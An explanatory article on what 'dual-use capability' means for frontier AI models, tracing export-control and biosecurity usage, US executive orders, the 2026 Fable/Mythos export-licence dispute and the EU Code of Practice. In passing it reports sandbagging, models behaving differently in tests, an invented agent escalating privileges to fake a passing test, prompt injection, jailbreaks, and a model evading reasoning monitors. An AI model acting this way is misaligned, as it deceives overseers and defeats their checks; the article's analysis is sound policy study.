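# Dual-use capabilities in frontier AI models: what the term covers and how it differs from misuse and unintended behaviour

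## Where the term comes from, and the distinctions it depends on

A dual-use capability is an AI model's ability to do something that is useful for legitimate work but could also contribute materially to severe harm. The usual examples are finding software flaws, which helps programmers repair a program and intruders break into it, and designing proteins, which could yield a medicine or a toxin. The term is mostly applied to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because they can do the widest range of expert work.

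"Dual-use" is much older than these models. Export-control officials and biologists both had it first, and they meant different things by it.

### Goods with a military use

In export control, a dual-use item is one that both civilians and armed forces can use. The main international agreement on such exports is the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996. According to the WTO's *Wassenaar Arrangement on Export Controls for Conventional Arms and Dual-Use Goods*, it aims to prevent destabilising build-ups of arms and to keep arms from terrorists. CFG's *Double-edged tech*, a briefing on AI by a European think tank, puts the membership at 42 countries. The members keep common lists of goods and technologies, which each country applies through its own law. They last amended the lists in December 2025, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists*.

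The Wassenaar Arrangement's published criteria (2018) require an item on its dual-use list to be a "major or key" element in developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities. Officials also consider whether buyers could get the item from non-members, whether governments can control its export effectively, whether they can specify it clearly and objectively, and whether another control regime already covers it. The criteria do not include harm to civilians. Because the additional considerations are practical, an item that is not on the list can still have military uses.

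European and American law both start from a contrast between civil and military uses, and both have widened it. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, the EU's official summary of its 2021 regulation, defines dual-use items as those with both civil and military uses, including software and technology. It adds that the regulation also has controls to stop cybersurveillance technology from being used to violate human rights, a harm that need not involve the military. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Dual use exports* (2001) contrasted civil uses with "military and other strategic uses", such as nuclear ones. By March 2025 the same paragraph, in BIS's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, listed terrorism alongside the military applications.

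The American list covered biology and computing, the two fields that dominate the discussion of AI, all along. The University of South Alabama's *Examples of dual-use items* gives the list's ten categories, which include microorganisms and toxins, computers, and information security. AI models fit less easily into existing rules. CFG found in 2024 that none of the widely accepted multilateral frameworks explicitly classed advanced AI as dual-use, and that the Wassenaar and EU rules exempt software generally available to the public.

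### Research that others could turn to harm

In the life sciences, the term describes research. A biologist who studies how a virus spreads in order to prepare a vaccine may produce knowledge that someone else could use to start an outbreak. *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 report from the US National Research Council, proposed that reviewers examine certain "experiments of concern", such as those that would make a vaccine ineffective. A federal advisory board later helped establish the label "dual-use research of concern". The US government issued oversight policies for such research in 2012 and 2014, added guidance on potential pandemic pathogens in 2017, and merged these into a single policy in 2024.

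All of these have now been superseded. The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May the White House ordered its science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than a year after the order. The words "dual use" appear in it only in the titles of older policies.

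The new central category is "dangerous gain-of-function" research. It covers work with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, and that could have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making the agent more harmful, helping it to spread, resist drugs or evade detection, and reviving an extinct agent. The seven are close to those in the 2012 policy, so much of the substance remains under the new name. The restrictions are harsher than in the older policies, which provided for "oversight", as their titles put it. Federal agencies may no longer fund dangerous gain-of-function research at all, and they may fund work that could reach one of the outcomes only after an independent body has reviewed it. A separate category, "international research of concern", covers research in countries that the US government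 distrusts or whose oversight it considers inadequate.

Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their own guidance. The 2025 order's suspension of federally funded potential gain-of-function research stays in place until they have done so and the review system exists.

Purely computational work is mostly outside the prohibition. A team may use software to design a novel biological agent, provided that no "entity of concern" takes part, but the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. The term "dual-use research" suggests that someone else misapplies honest results. The definition of dangerous gain-of-function research doesn't specify who causes the harm, so it covers both that misuse and a leak from the researchers' own laboratory.

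### Where the two meanings part

Export officials control night-vision equipment even though some of its military uses harm no civilians. Firefighters and wildlife film crews use image intensifiers, and so do soldiers. An army might issue them to helicopter crews, for example, so that they can collect the wounded after dark.

A saboteur could use published research to make a crop disease infect a new host and ruin a region's harvest. This would involve no armed force, and no listed item would need to cross a border. Yet the U.S. Government counts lost agricultural trade among the consequences that make research dangerous.

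Writers on AI have mostly adopted the biologists' meaning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped prepare, defines "dual-use science" as research and technology with beneficial applications that people could also misuse to cause harm. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which brought "dual-use foundation models" into official language, also addressed severe dangers. There is good reason to prefer this meaning, because almost any general-purpose model would be dual-use if military usefulness were the only test. An army could use one to draft supply schedules, for example.

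Both older traditions needed a limit of this kind. Wassenaar members look for a major or key contribution, and biosecurity officials look for serious consequences. A usable definition for AI combines the two, requiring that the model's contribution be material and the harm severe. Researchers call this contribution uplift, and it is hard to measure. Some people prefer the term "dangerous capability", which refers to an ability's potential for severe harm, whether or not it has a legitimate use. American biosecurity policy made a similar change of emphasis in 2026, when it replaced "dual use" with "dangerous".

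### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The Wassenaar criterion of a clear and objective specification suits a machine tool, whose precision an official can read off a data sheet. A general-purpose AI model has no such sheet, because it learns its skills from very large amounts of data instead of having engineers program them one by one. Its developers have to find out after training what it can do.

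Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks that a person or system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". For example, a model asked in a chat window whether a page of code is safe might point to one careless line. Given the whole program, a way to run it, debugging tools and several hundred attempts, the same model might find a flaw through which an attacker could take over the machine. The chat alone would have understated the model's ability. The condition that matters for severe harm is a capable and persistent user. A capability is therefore best understood as what a model can do when people prompt, equip and test it well, whether or not it does so in ordinary use.

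Drawing out that full ability is called elicitation. Testers try better prompts, add tools, train the model further or let it try many times. This can reveal much more ability than a casual chat does. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one AI system with access to conventional security tools found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, and others that nobody had planted. Bengio and colleagues also mention outside groups that reportedly got more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release testing had measured, by adding "scaffolding", extra software that helps a model carry out a task.

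Tests can also overstate a model's ability. The test questions may have been in its training data, or it may do well when given the source code but badly against a system whose code it cannot see. One AI system in 2025 placed in the top 3% of a hacking contest for high-school students and solved nothing in a professional one. Stronger models have come out since, but their results still depend on the test conditions. On the whole, a failed test is weaker evidence than a passed one, because the model might have succeeded if the testers had kept trying. A pass shows that the model can do the task under those conditions, unless it had simply memorised the answer.

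Propensity, unlike capability, is what a model tends to do in given circumstances. The flaw-finding model may be able to write a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw, but almost never do it because its developer trained it to decline. If testers ask for an exploit a thousand times and get three that work, the model has the capability but a very low propensity to comply. Testers measure propensity by how often something happens and capability by the best the model can do. Alignment concerns propensity, and Bengio and colleagues define it as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Alignment training may therefore change what a model tends to do without changing what it can do.

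Capability and propensity can be hard to separate in practice. If a model performs below its real level in a test, which researchers call sandbagging, the result understates its capability because of a propensity. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, so good conduct in a test may not carry over.

Safeguards limit what users can obtain from a model. They include refusals, filters on requests and answers, monitoring, and restricted access. They can keep most people from using an ability without removing it from the model. Users still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, users can remove the safeguards more easily and run the model without monitoring. Testers therefore have to get around the safeguards to measure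 what the model can do, but leave them on to measure what the public can get from it.

### What a user does with it, and what it does unasked

Misuse is a person's use of a model for a harmful end. Suppose two people ask the flaw-finding model to look for weaknesses in the same web server. One maintains the server and repairs what the model finds, while the other plans to extort money from a hospital that runs it. The model may do exactly the same work for both, but only the second case is misuse. The cases differ in purpose and permission, which may not be apparent from the request. Much misuse involves no dual-use capability. For example, a swindler who has a model write scam messages is using a skill that every office assistant has.

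Unintended behaviour is anything a model does that neither its developer nor its user wanted. Suppose a programmer runs the flaw-finding model as an agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a long task by itself, and asks it to get a failing software test to pass. The agent discovers a weakness in the test server, gives itself administrator rights and changes the recorded result. Nobody misused the model, since the programmer wanted working code and the developer wanted an honest assistant. The example is invented, but Bengio and colleagues report a milder version, in which models have increasingly been finding and exploiting loopholes in the tests people give them.

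Some cases involve both misuse and unintended behaviour. In prompt injection, an outsider can turn an agent against its user by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent will read. The agent's conduct is unintended from the user's perspective, but it is also successful misuse by the outsider. Classifying such cases therefore requires asking which person wanted the harm, not only whether someone did.

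### Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI by how the harm comes about. Malicious use is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. It includes fraud and other crime with AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions are failures to operate as the developer or user intended, ranging from invented facts and faulty code to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. Systemic risks come from wide deployment across society and the economy, and the examples given are disruption of the labour market and the weakening of people's ability to make their own informed choices. Bengio and colleagues say the categories are not exhaustive and can overlap. For example, manipulation can be deliberate, as in a scam, or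 a side effect of tuning a companion app to keep people talking.

A capability can contribute to harm in all of these categories, but it belongs to none of them because it is not yet a way of causing harm. The ability to find software flaws helps the extortionist (malicious use) and lets the agent break into the test server (a malfunction). It could also cause systemic harm if most software firms handed their security reviews to the same few models. Junior reviewers would lose their jobs, the remaining staff would stop checking closely, and any flaw the models missed would go unnoticed at all of those firms at once, leaving them more fragile even without an attacker.

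Bengio and colleagues describe systemic risks as arising from changes in behaviour, organisations and social structures "rather than directly from AI capabilities". Capabilities matter there because people adopt a model for what it can do. The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in nearly the opposite sense, for risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A document on "systemic risk" may therefore be about job losses or about help with weapons, depending on which definition its writers use.

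The route also determines which remedies could work. Closing the extortionist's account does not affect the agent on the test server. Tighter limits on that agent's permissions would help there, but they would not affect an extortionist who has downloaded a model.

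## Definitions in law and government policy

Governments that put duties on the makers of powerful AI models must decide which models the duties cover. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, nobody can enforce or comply with such a rule without a way to tell whether it covers a given product. American presidents have tried twice since 2023 to define these models, with very different results, and soon after the second attempt the Commerce Department turned to export controls. The EU uses a longer list of factors that can make a model risky.

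### The "dual-use foundation model"

*Executive Order 14110*, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, defines a "dual-use foundation model". Foundation models are large models that developers train once on general material and then adapt to many tasks. To count as dual-use under the order, a model had to meet several conditions at once.

Some of the definition's conditions concern how developers build the model. It must learn from "broad data", generally by self-supervision, which means that it trains on tasks drawn from the data itself, such as predicting the next word of a text, and doesn't need people to label examples. It must also be applicable in a wide range of contexts, which excludes a program that only reads chest X-rays, however good it is. Finally, it must contain "at least tens of billions of parameters", the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's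 answers. A model with eight billion parameters therefore doesn't qualify, even if somebody has trained it to be excellent at breaking into networks. Size is easy to check, but it is a proxy for ability, and *Legal Considerations* describes the amount of computation used in training as a more reliable one.

The definition's main condition is that the model performs very well at seriously risky tasks or "could be easily modified" to do so. The wording about modification means a developer could not escape the definition by pointing to how the released version behaves. A model that gives vague answers about toxins would count if a competent programmer could train it further over a weekend and get precise ones. This fits the view of capability as what a model can do when people equip and test it well. The order sets no measure for "easily", though, so a developer would have had to guess how much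 time, money and skill still qualified.

The risk must be to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order's opening section lists fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation among the harms of irresponsible AI use, but the definition includes none of them. Being good at writing scam letters would not have made a model dual-use unless the scams threatened the economy as a whole.

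Three examples follow, introduced by "such as", so the list is open:

- The model makes it substantially easier for non-experts to make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. This is a comparison with what the same people could do without the model, and the order doesn't fix how large the difference must be, a problem that the federal standards institute NIST later took up in its guidance on misuse risk.
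- The model enables powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets. Here the order does not mention non-experts. Help to a skilled intruder would count as well.
- The model permits the evasion of human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation".

The order's definition of a dual-use model does not mention beneficial uses. Its breadth requirement could be read as implying them, since a model with many applications will have some good ones. But the dangerous ability itself needs no good application. For example, a model's ability to hide its activity from the people who run it would qualify, though few legitimate uses seem to depend on that ability. Despite the dual-use label, the definition is closer to that of a dangerous capability.

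The definition covers models even if developers supply them with technical safeguards, presumably because users get around safeguards and a thief who copies the model can remove them. As a result, two models with equal ability get the same label even if one sits behind strict filters and anybody can download the other. That seems acceptable for a duty to report, where officials want to know what exists, but it would be a crude basis for deciding which models the public may use.

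Unlike the other examples, the one about human control does not require a malicious user. A person might use a deceptive model to escape oversight, but a model could also deceive its operators when nobody wants it to, which is unintended behaviour. In 2023 this was still a worry about the future. A footnote to the *Glossary* by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) called it an "as-yet speculative risk" and added that AI agents could not yet do complex or open-ended tasks independently. That assessment is now outdated, because by August 2026 rogue agents had broken into real companies, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

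In the same glossary, NTIA uses "foundation model" as shorthand for the order's longer term, but warns that AI researchers use the phrase more broadly, without the size requirement, and that not all foundation models necessarily display "dual-use" capabilities. "Foundation" describes how a model came about and how widely people can apply it, while "dual-use" describes something it can do. A developer can therefore build a very large general model and still not know, before testing, whether it has dual-use capabilities.

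### Computing power as a substitute

Biden's order required companies to report to the government if they were developing such models or intended to. Nobody can test the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet, so the order directed the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting and provided a temporary rule until it did. The temporary rule covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the threshold was 10^23, a thousandth as many.

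*Legal Considerations* explains why lawmakers like this kind of test. Developers can estimate the computation before they start, officials can verify it afterwards, and more computation tends to produce more capable models. But computation is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. As training methods improve, developers can get the same capability from less computation, so a fixed threshold gradually lets dangerous models through. It could also cover a very large model that is poor at everything on the order's list.

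The order's two tests covered different sets of models. A specialised protein-design program might fail the main definition, since its data is not broad and its uses are few, but its developer would still have had to report it if the training passed 10^23 operations. The lower figure made sense as a precaution about biology but had little to do with foundation models.

California's legislators tried to keep a compute threshold from going out of date in SB 1047, a bill on frontier models that the governor vetoed in 2024. An early version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size, however little computation it had used. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators removed this capability clause and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. The capability clause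 would have brought more models under the bill over time, while the cost requirement would have exempted more as computation got cheaper.

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### A secret threshold for hacking ability

Trump issued his own order on advanced models on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, introduces the term "covered frontier model" but does not publicly define it. It gives agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government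 networks, decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials.

Participation is voluntary. Developers can ask whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

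The order's definition is narrower than the 2023 one because it covers only computer security. A model that was mediocre at hacking would stay below the threshold even if it could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent or was good at deceiving its operators. But the order deals more openly with the benefits of the ability it covers. It directs the cybersecurity agency CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including, where appropriate, covered frontier models, since the ability that brings these models under review also makes them useful to defenders. The Congressional Research Service compares the category to dual-use goods under the Wassenaar Arrangement, such as lasers and sensors, which officials want to examine early because they have both civilian and military uses.

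Officials have reason to keep the test secret, because a published set of hacking tasks would tell attackers what officials think a model can do, and developers could train on the questions. But secrecy makes the threshold hard for anyone else to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody with technical expertise outside the process can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the evaluation standards, while cleared agencies make the final decision, and that NIST publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The Congressional Research Service notes that major developers might decline to take part, that officials might draw the criteria too narrowly, and that 30 days might be too short to find the problems.

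Officials finished the framework around the start of August 2026. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed this on 3 August without giving details of its contents, and said industry partners would discuss it at the White House the next day. Stanciuc describes voluntary tests, held before wider release, of how well frontier models can attack computer systems. In October the Federation of American Scientists was still criticising the absence of a public definition. Outsiders therefore know what kind of ability the tests measure, but not how much of it makes a model "covered".

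### Export licences for two models

Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed licensing, the administration imposed a licence requirement under a different law. The requirement applied to two versions of one underlying model, both of which the AI company Anthropic had released on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had heavy safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

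On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

According to a Bloomberg report carried by the News Times (2026), Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary, but cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two provisions. One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that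 an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

An administration official gave Axios more specific grounds (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*). The official said that another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, or got round its safeguards. The official also said that the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak concerned Fable. Researchers at Amazon had prompted the model to identify a number of software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

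Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, something defenders do every day. The company argued that a general standard of recalling products over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new frontier releases, but it accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process. In later tests, described in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could identify the same flaws. Every model the company tried could reproduce the exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

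Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but its argument resembles one that export officials use. Wassenaar members ask whether buyers could get an item elsewhere before they control it. The government published no competing evaluation. Four Members of Congress (2026) wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether the capability of concern was unique to one model and whether the department had judged all models by the same standard. These were the right questions, because the Amazon finding shows only that a safeguard failed on a task that weaker models could also perform, which reveals little about what the underlying model can do.

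The government's concern also had some basis. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable shares the underlying model, so Biden's definition would have treated the two alike. Anthropic's claim that Fable offers attackers nothing unique is about what users can get from it despite the safeguards. Officials who doubted those safeguards had reason to worry about Fable too, even if the demonstration they saw was unimpressive.

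On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees from the requirement, but only for Mythos, after the department assessed "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June, he lifted the controls on both models, and access to Fable returned worldwide the next day, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

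Engadget quotes Lutnick as saying that Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks". The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, access to their safeguards for testing, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. It also committed staff and computing power to joint research, but none of these measures reduced the underlying model's capabilities.

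### An old meaning applied to a new kind of item

The licence order applied the export-control meaning of dual-use. Its legal basis was the risk that a foreign military's intelligence services would use a civilian product, and the main statute behind it is the department's primary authority for "dual-use" export controls, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). But the reported fear was that anyone who got past the safeguards could find and exploit software flaws, which is closer to the biologists' meaning. The order required no licence for Americans, even though an American extortionist is as dangerous to a hospital as a foreign one.

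The military-intelligence rule names particular countries, but Lutnick applied the requirement to foreign nationals everywhere, a step the law firm Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. The firm accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

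A harder question is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. A user abroad can send requests and receive answers while the model's weights, or parameters, stay on the company's computers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to software is not an export when no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it lacked that power.

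Harvard Law Review considers that the department might reply that access to a model does eventually hand over the technology, because rivals can send the model huge numbers of questions and train their own on the answers, a practice called distillation. But the same rules don't treat giving a foreign national a finished program in the United States as an export, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code. The possibility of distillation therefore probably doesn't make access an export either. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's powers.

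The withdrawal a week later left other developers without a rule to follow. The order named two products and specified no level of ability, so a company with a similar model could not tell whether it might receive a similar order. The head of the department's export-control bureau told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could instead publish technical parameters that would trigger control. AI models would then be controlled more like the machine tools on the older lists, if someone can find parameters that correspond to the ability.

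### Capabilities and propensities in the EU's code

The EU's AI Act regulates developers of general-purpose models and places extra duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". It attributes this risk to "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The standard therefore rises as the most advanced models improve, and it depends more on how models compare than on any particular harm. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order, but the Commission can also designate models trained with less computation.

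In July 2025 the European Commission published its voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI*, which explains how developers can comply. The safety and security chapter lists sources of systemic risk under separate headings, starting with fourteen capabilities. Offensive cyber and CBRN capabilities come first, but the list also includes using tools, planning far ahead, learning new tasks, and handling images and sound. Customers pay for most of these capabilities, and the list doesn't divide them into dangerous and useful ones.

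The code lists propensities separately and defines them as "inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns". The ten entries include misalignment with human intent, lawlessness, inventing facts, and colluding with other AI systems. Deception shows why the separation is useful, since the code lists the ability to deceive as a capability and a "tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways", such as to deceive, as a propensity. Biden's example about evading human control did not distinguish capability from propensity.

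The code's division between capabilities and propensities is imperfect. It lists "lack of performance reliability" as a propensity, although this could equally be a limit on what the model can do. Some risks also involve both, such as loss of control, which the code traces to the ability to self-replicate and to power-seeking behaviour.

The code also lists features of the model's circumstances, which it calls affordances and other sources of risk. These include the tools a model can reach, how closely people supervise it, how easily someone could remove its safeguards, and the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse it. The code therefore treats misuse as part of the model's circumstances, separate from what the model can do and what it tends to do. This makes the code better suited than either American order to a case like Fable's, where the ability stayed the same and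 the argument was about the safeguards.

The code requires developers to assess four risks in every case: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The CBRN entry covers "attacks or accidents", so it applies even without a malicious user. Like Biden's definition, the code also covers capabilities that safeguards would block, since its assessments generally include versions of the model with few or no safeguards.

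Developers do most of the testing themselves. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, they compare their estimates with predefined risk tiers, which must be measurable and based on capabilities. Propensities thus help to identify a risk, but the limits that developers must not exceed are defined mainly by capabilities. Developers also decide how much risk is acceptable. Meta refused to sign the code, but companies that refuse are still bound by the Act.

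The table compares the texts.

| Text | What it counts | How it is tested | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, main definition (revoked) | Large general models that are good at seriously dangerous tasks, or could easily become so | By performance, disregarding safeguards; the definition sets no particular test | Small and specialised models; any mention of benefit |
| Executive Order 14110, temporary reporting rule (revoked) | Models above 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | By adding up the computation | What the model can actually do |
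| Executive Order 14409 | Models above a threshold of cyber ability | By a classified benchmark; the NSA director decides | Biology, chemistry and loss of control; developers who decline to take part |
| Licence order of June 2026 (withdrawn) | Foreign nationals' access to two named models | By no published test | All other models; access by Americans |
| EU Code of Practice | Capabilities, propensities and circumstances that could cause systemic risk | By developers' own evaluations, against tiers they set in advance | Developers who do not sign, though the AI Act still binds them; a common limit on acceptable risk |

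## Definitions used by researchers and AI companies

The American and European texts attach duties to models or to people's access to them. Researchers disagree about the more basic question of whether "dual-use" describes an ability or an event. Some call a model's skill at finding software flaws dual-use as soon as the model has it, because somebody could use it to cause harm, while others reserve the term for the harmful use itself.

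### Dual use as something people do

*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023), a paper for researchers in natural language processing, defines dual use as "malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts that were developed without harmful intent". Artefacts here include code, data and models. For example, to study elections, a university group might release a program that sorts social-media posts by political opinion, and a gang might then use it to pick out people to threaten. Under this definition, the gang's reuse is the dual use, and the program's potential for misuse doesn't count as dual use until someone acts on it.

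Kaffee and colleagues drew on an anonymous online survey they ran from April to June 2022. Of the 256 participants, 48 answered every question, and the team discarded the other responses. Most of the 48 worked at universities, and nearly all lived in Europe or North America, so the percentages are a weak guide to the wider field. The team showed respondents a trial definition, which covered any task that people could deliberately use for a harmful purpose as well as its main one. 56% agreed with it, but a majority found it too vague, and some asked what "task" and "harmful" meant. The team then changed the definition from describing tasks that people *can* misuse, which is the ability view, to describing the misuse itself.

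Of the respondents, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research and 46% thought about it often or always, but the largest group (31.8%) took no steps to prevent misuse of their work. The harms they named included manipulation, surveillance, fraud, censorship and plagiarism. Few of these are on the scale of a pandemic, so a definition based on them covers far more than governments usually mean by dual use.

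Kaffee and colleagues exclude unintended side effects, such as gender bias in machine translation, from their definition of dual use. This separates misuse from accidents, which need different remedies. The exclusion had to be explicit because two other language researchers had described dual use in 2016 as "unintended consequences of research", which is almost the opposite.

They also exclude tasks whose main use is harmful, giving the example of predicting how many offenders will commit further crimes. This exclusion is harder to apply because people would first have to agree on what counts as harm, and a court that consults such predictions presumably thinks it is protecting the public. It is also hard to apply to general-purpose models, which have no main use.

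A definition that requires malicious reuse to have already happened comes too late for frontier models. Officials deciding whether to warn hospitals about a model due next month have to act before anyone uses it for extortion. The definition also depends heavily on the maker's intentions. If a criminal gang and a security firm trained identical flaw-finding models, only the firm's could ever be dual-use, although a hospital would need the same defences against both. In practice, Kaffee and colleagues also consider misuse before it happens. They propose a checklist to help researchers consider how others might misuse their work, which requires asking what the work could do.

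### Dual use as something a model has

The ability view suits that kind of foresight better, but it requires a way to decide which abilities count. In 2024, researchers who wanted AI developers to warn the US government early about dual-use capabilities found no standard definition, so they borrowed the description in Biden's executive order. Many of the experts they interviewed independently complained that existing definitions were too vague.

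Vague definitions cause problems once companies have to report dual-use capabilities. A company that fears punishment for staying silent may report every trivial result, and officials will struggle to find the serious ones. Another may report nothing because it isn't sure that the law protects what it discloses.

The same researchers suggested a longer list of capabilities, which included CBRN weapons and hacking but also social engineering (deception, persuasion, manipulation and political strategy) and model autonomy (long-term planning, a model's awareness of its own situation, and the ability to copy itself and adapt). They wanted future definitions to specify what level of a capability poses a "serious risk" and to take account of defensive uses. They also thought a model's propensity to cause extreme harm might be worth reporting, though they distinguished this from its capabilities.

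A list like this is easier to apply than a general formula. Its entries were chosen because companies or governments already tested for them or planned to, or because other researchers had discussed them. The list is therefore a good record of what specialists worry about, but it doesn't show that every ability on it has two uses.

### Dangerous capabilities and the question of a second use

The 2024 researchers treated "dual-use capability" and "dangerous capability" as synonyms. Toby Shevlane and colleagues had used the latter term in a 2023 paper on testing models for extreme risks, which proposed testing for dangerous capabilities and, separately, for a model's propensity to use its capabilities for harm.

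A dangerous capability is not always dual-use, because it may have no good use. Blocking a capability that has honest users deprives those users of it, so the developer has to think about who should get access. The developer can simply try to remove a capability that has no honest users. Persuasion, deception and self-replication differ in whether they have honest uses.

Persuasion has legitimate uses. A model that helps people quit smoking has to work out what a particular smoker believes and what might change their mind, but a recruiter for a violent sect needs much the same skill.

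It is less clear that persuasion can do severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which abilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. It counts harm as severe if thousands die or suffer grave injuries, or if economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. In this version OpenAI dropped persuasion as a risk category because it did not fit the criteria, and argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical blog post, accepts that society has to respond but denies that this gets OpenAI "off the hook". The objection is fair, since a developer can be responsible for part of a problem that it can't solve alone. OpenAI still assesses the risk of harmful manipulation under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal obligations.

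Whether a model's ability to deceive has legitimate uses depends partly on whom it deceives. Misleading an outsider can be legitimate. Security teams set up fake servers to waste an intruder's time, and a model could play a scammer in a training course for bank staff. Deceiving the model's own operators is harder to justify, though one possible use is testing their oversight. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes tests in which the company pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade the systems that monitor its reasoning, and the model sometimes succeeded. But this hardly counts as a benefit, because nobody would need such a test if models lacked the ability.

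Self-replication, at least as OpenAI defines it, fails the test for dual use, although many of the skills it involves are ordinary. System administrators copy programs to rented servers and restart them after crashes, and companies will pay for AI agents that do the same. However, OpenAI's category of "autonomous replication and adaptation" also includes resisting shutdown and committing illegal acts that together cause severe harm, and nobody has a legitimate need for that combination. Because most of the skills involved are useful, a developer who removed them all would be left with a poor agent.

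### How three companies choose what to track

AI companies choose areas of risk and set capability thresholds in them, meaning levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. They mostly avoid arguing about the term "dual-use capabilities" itself.

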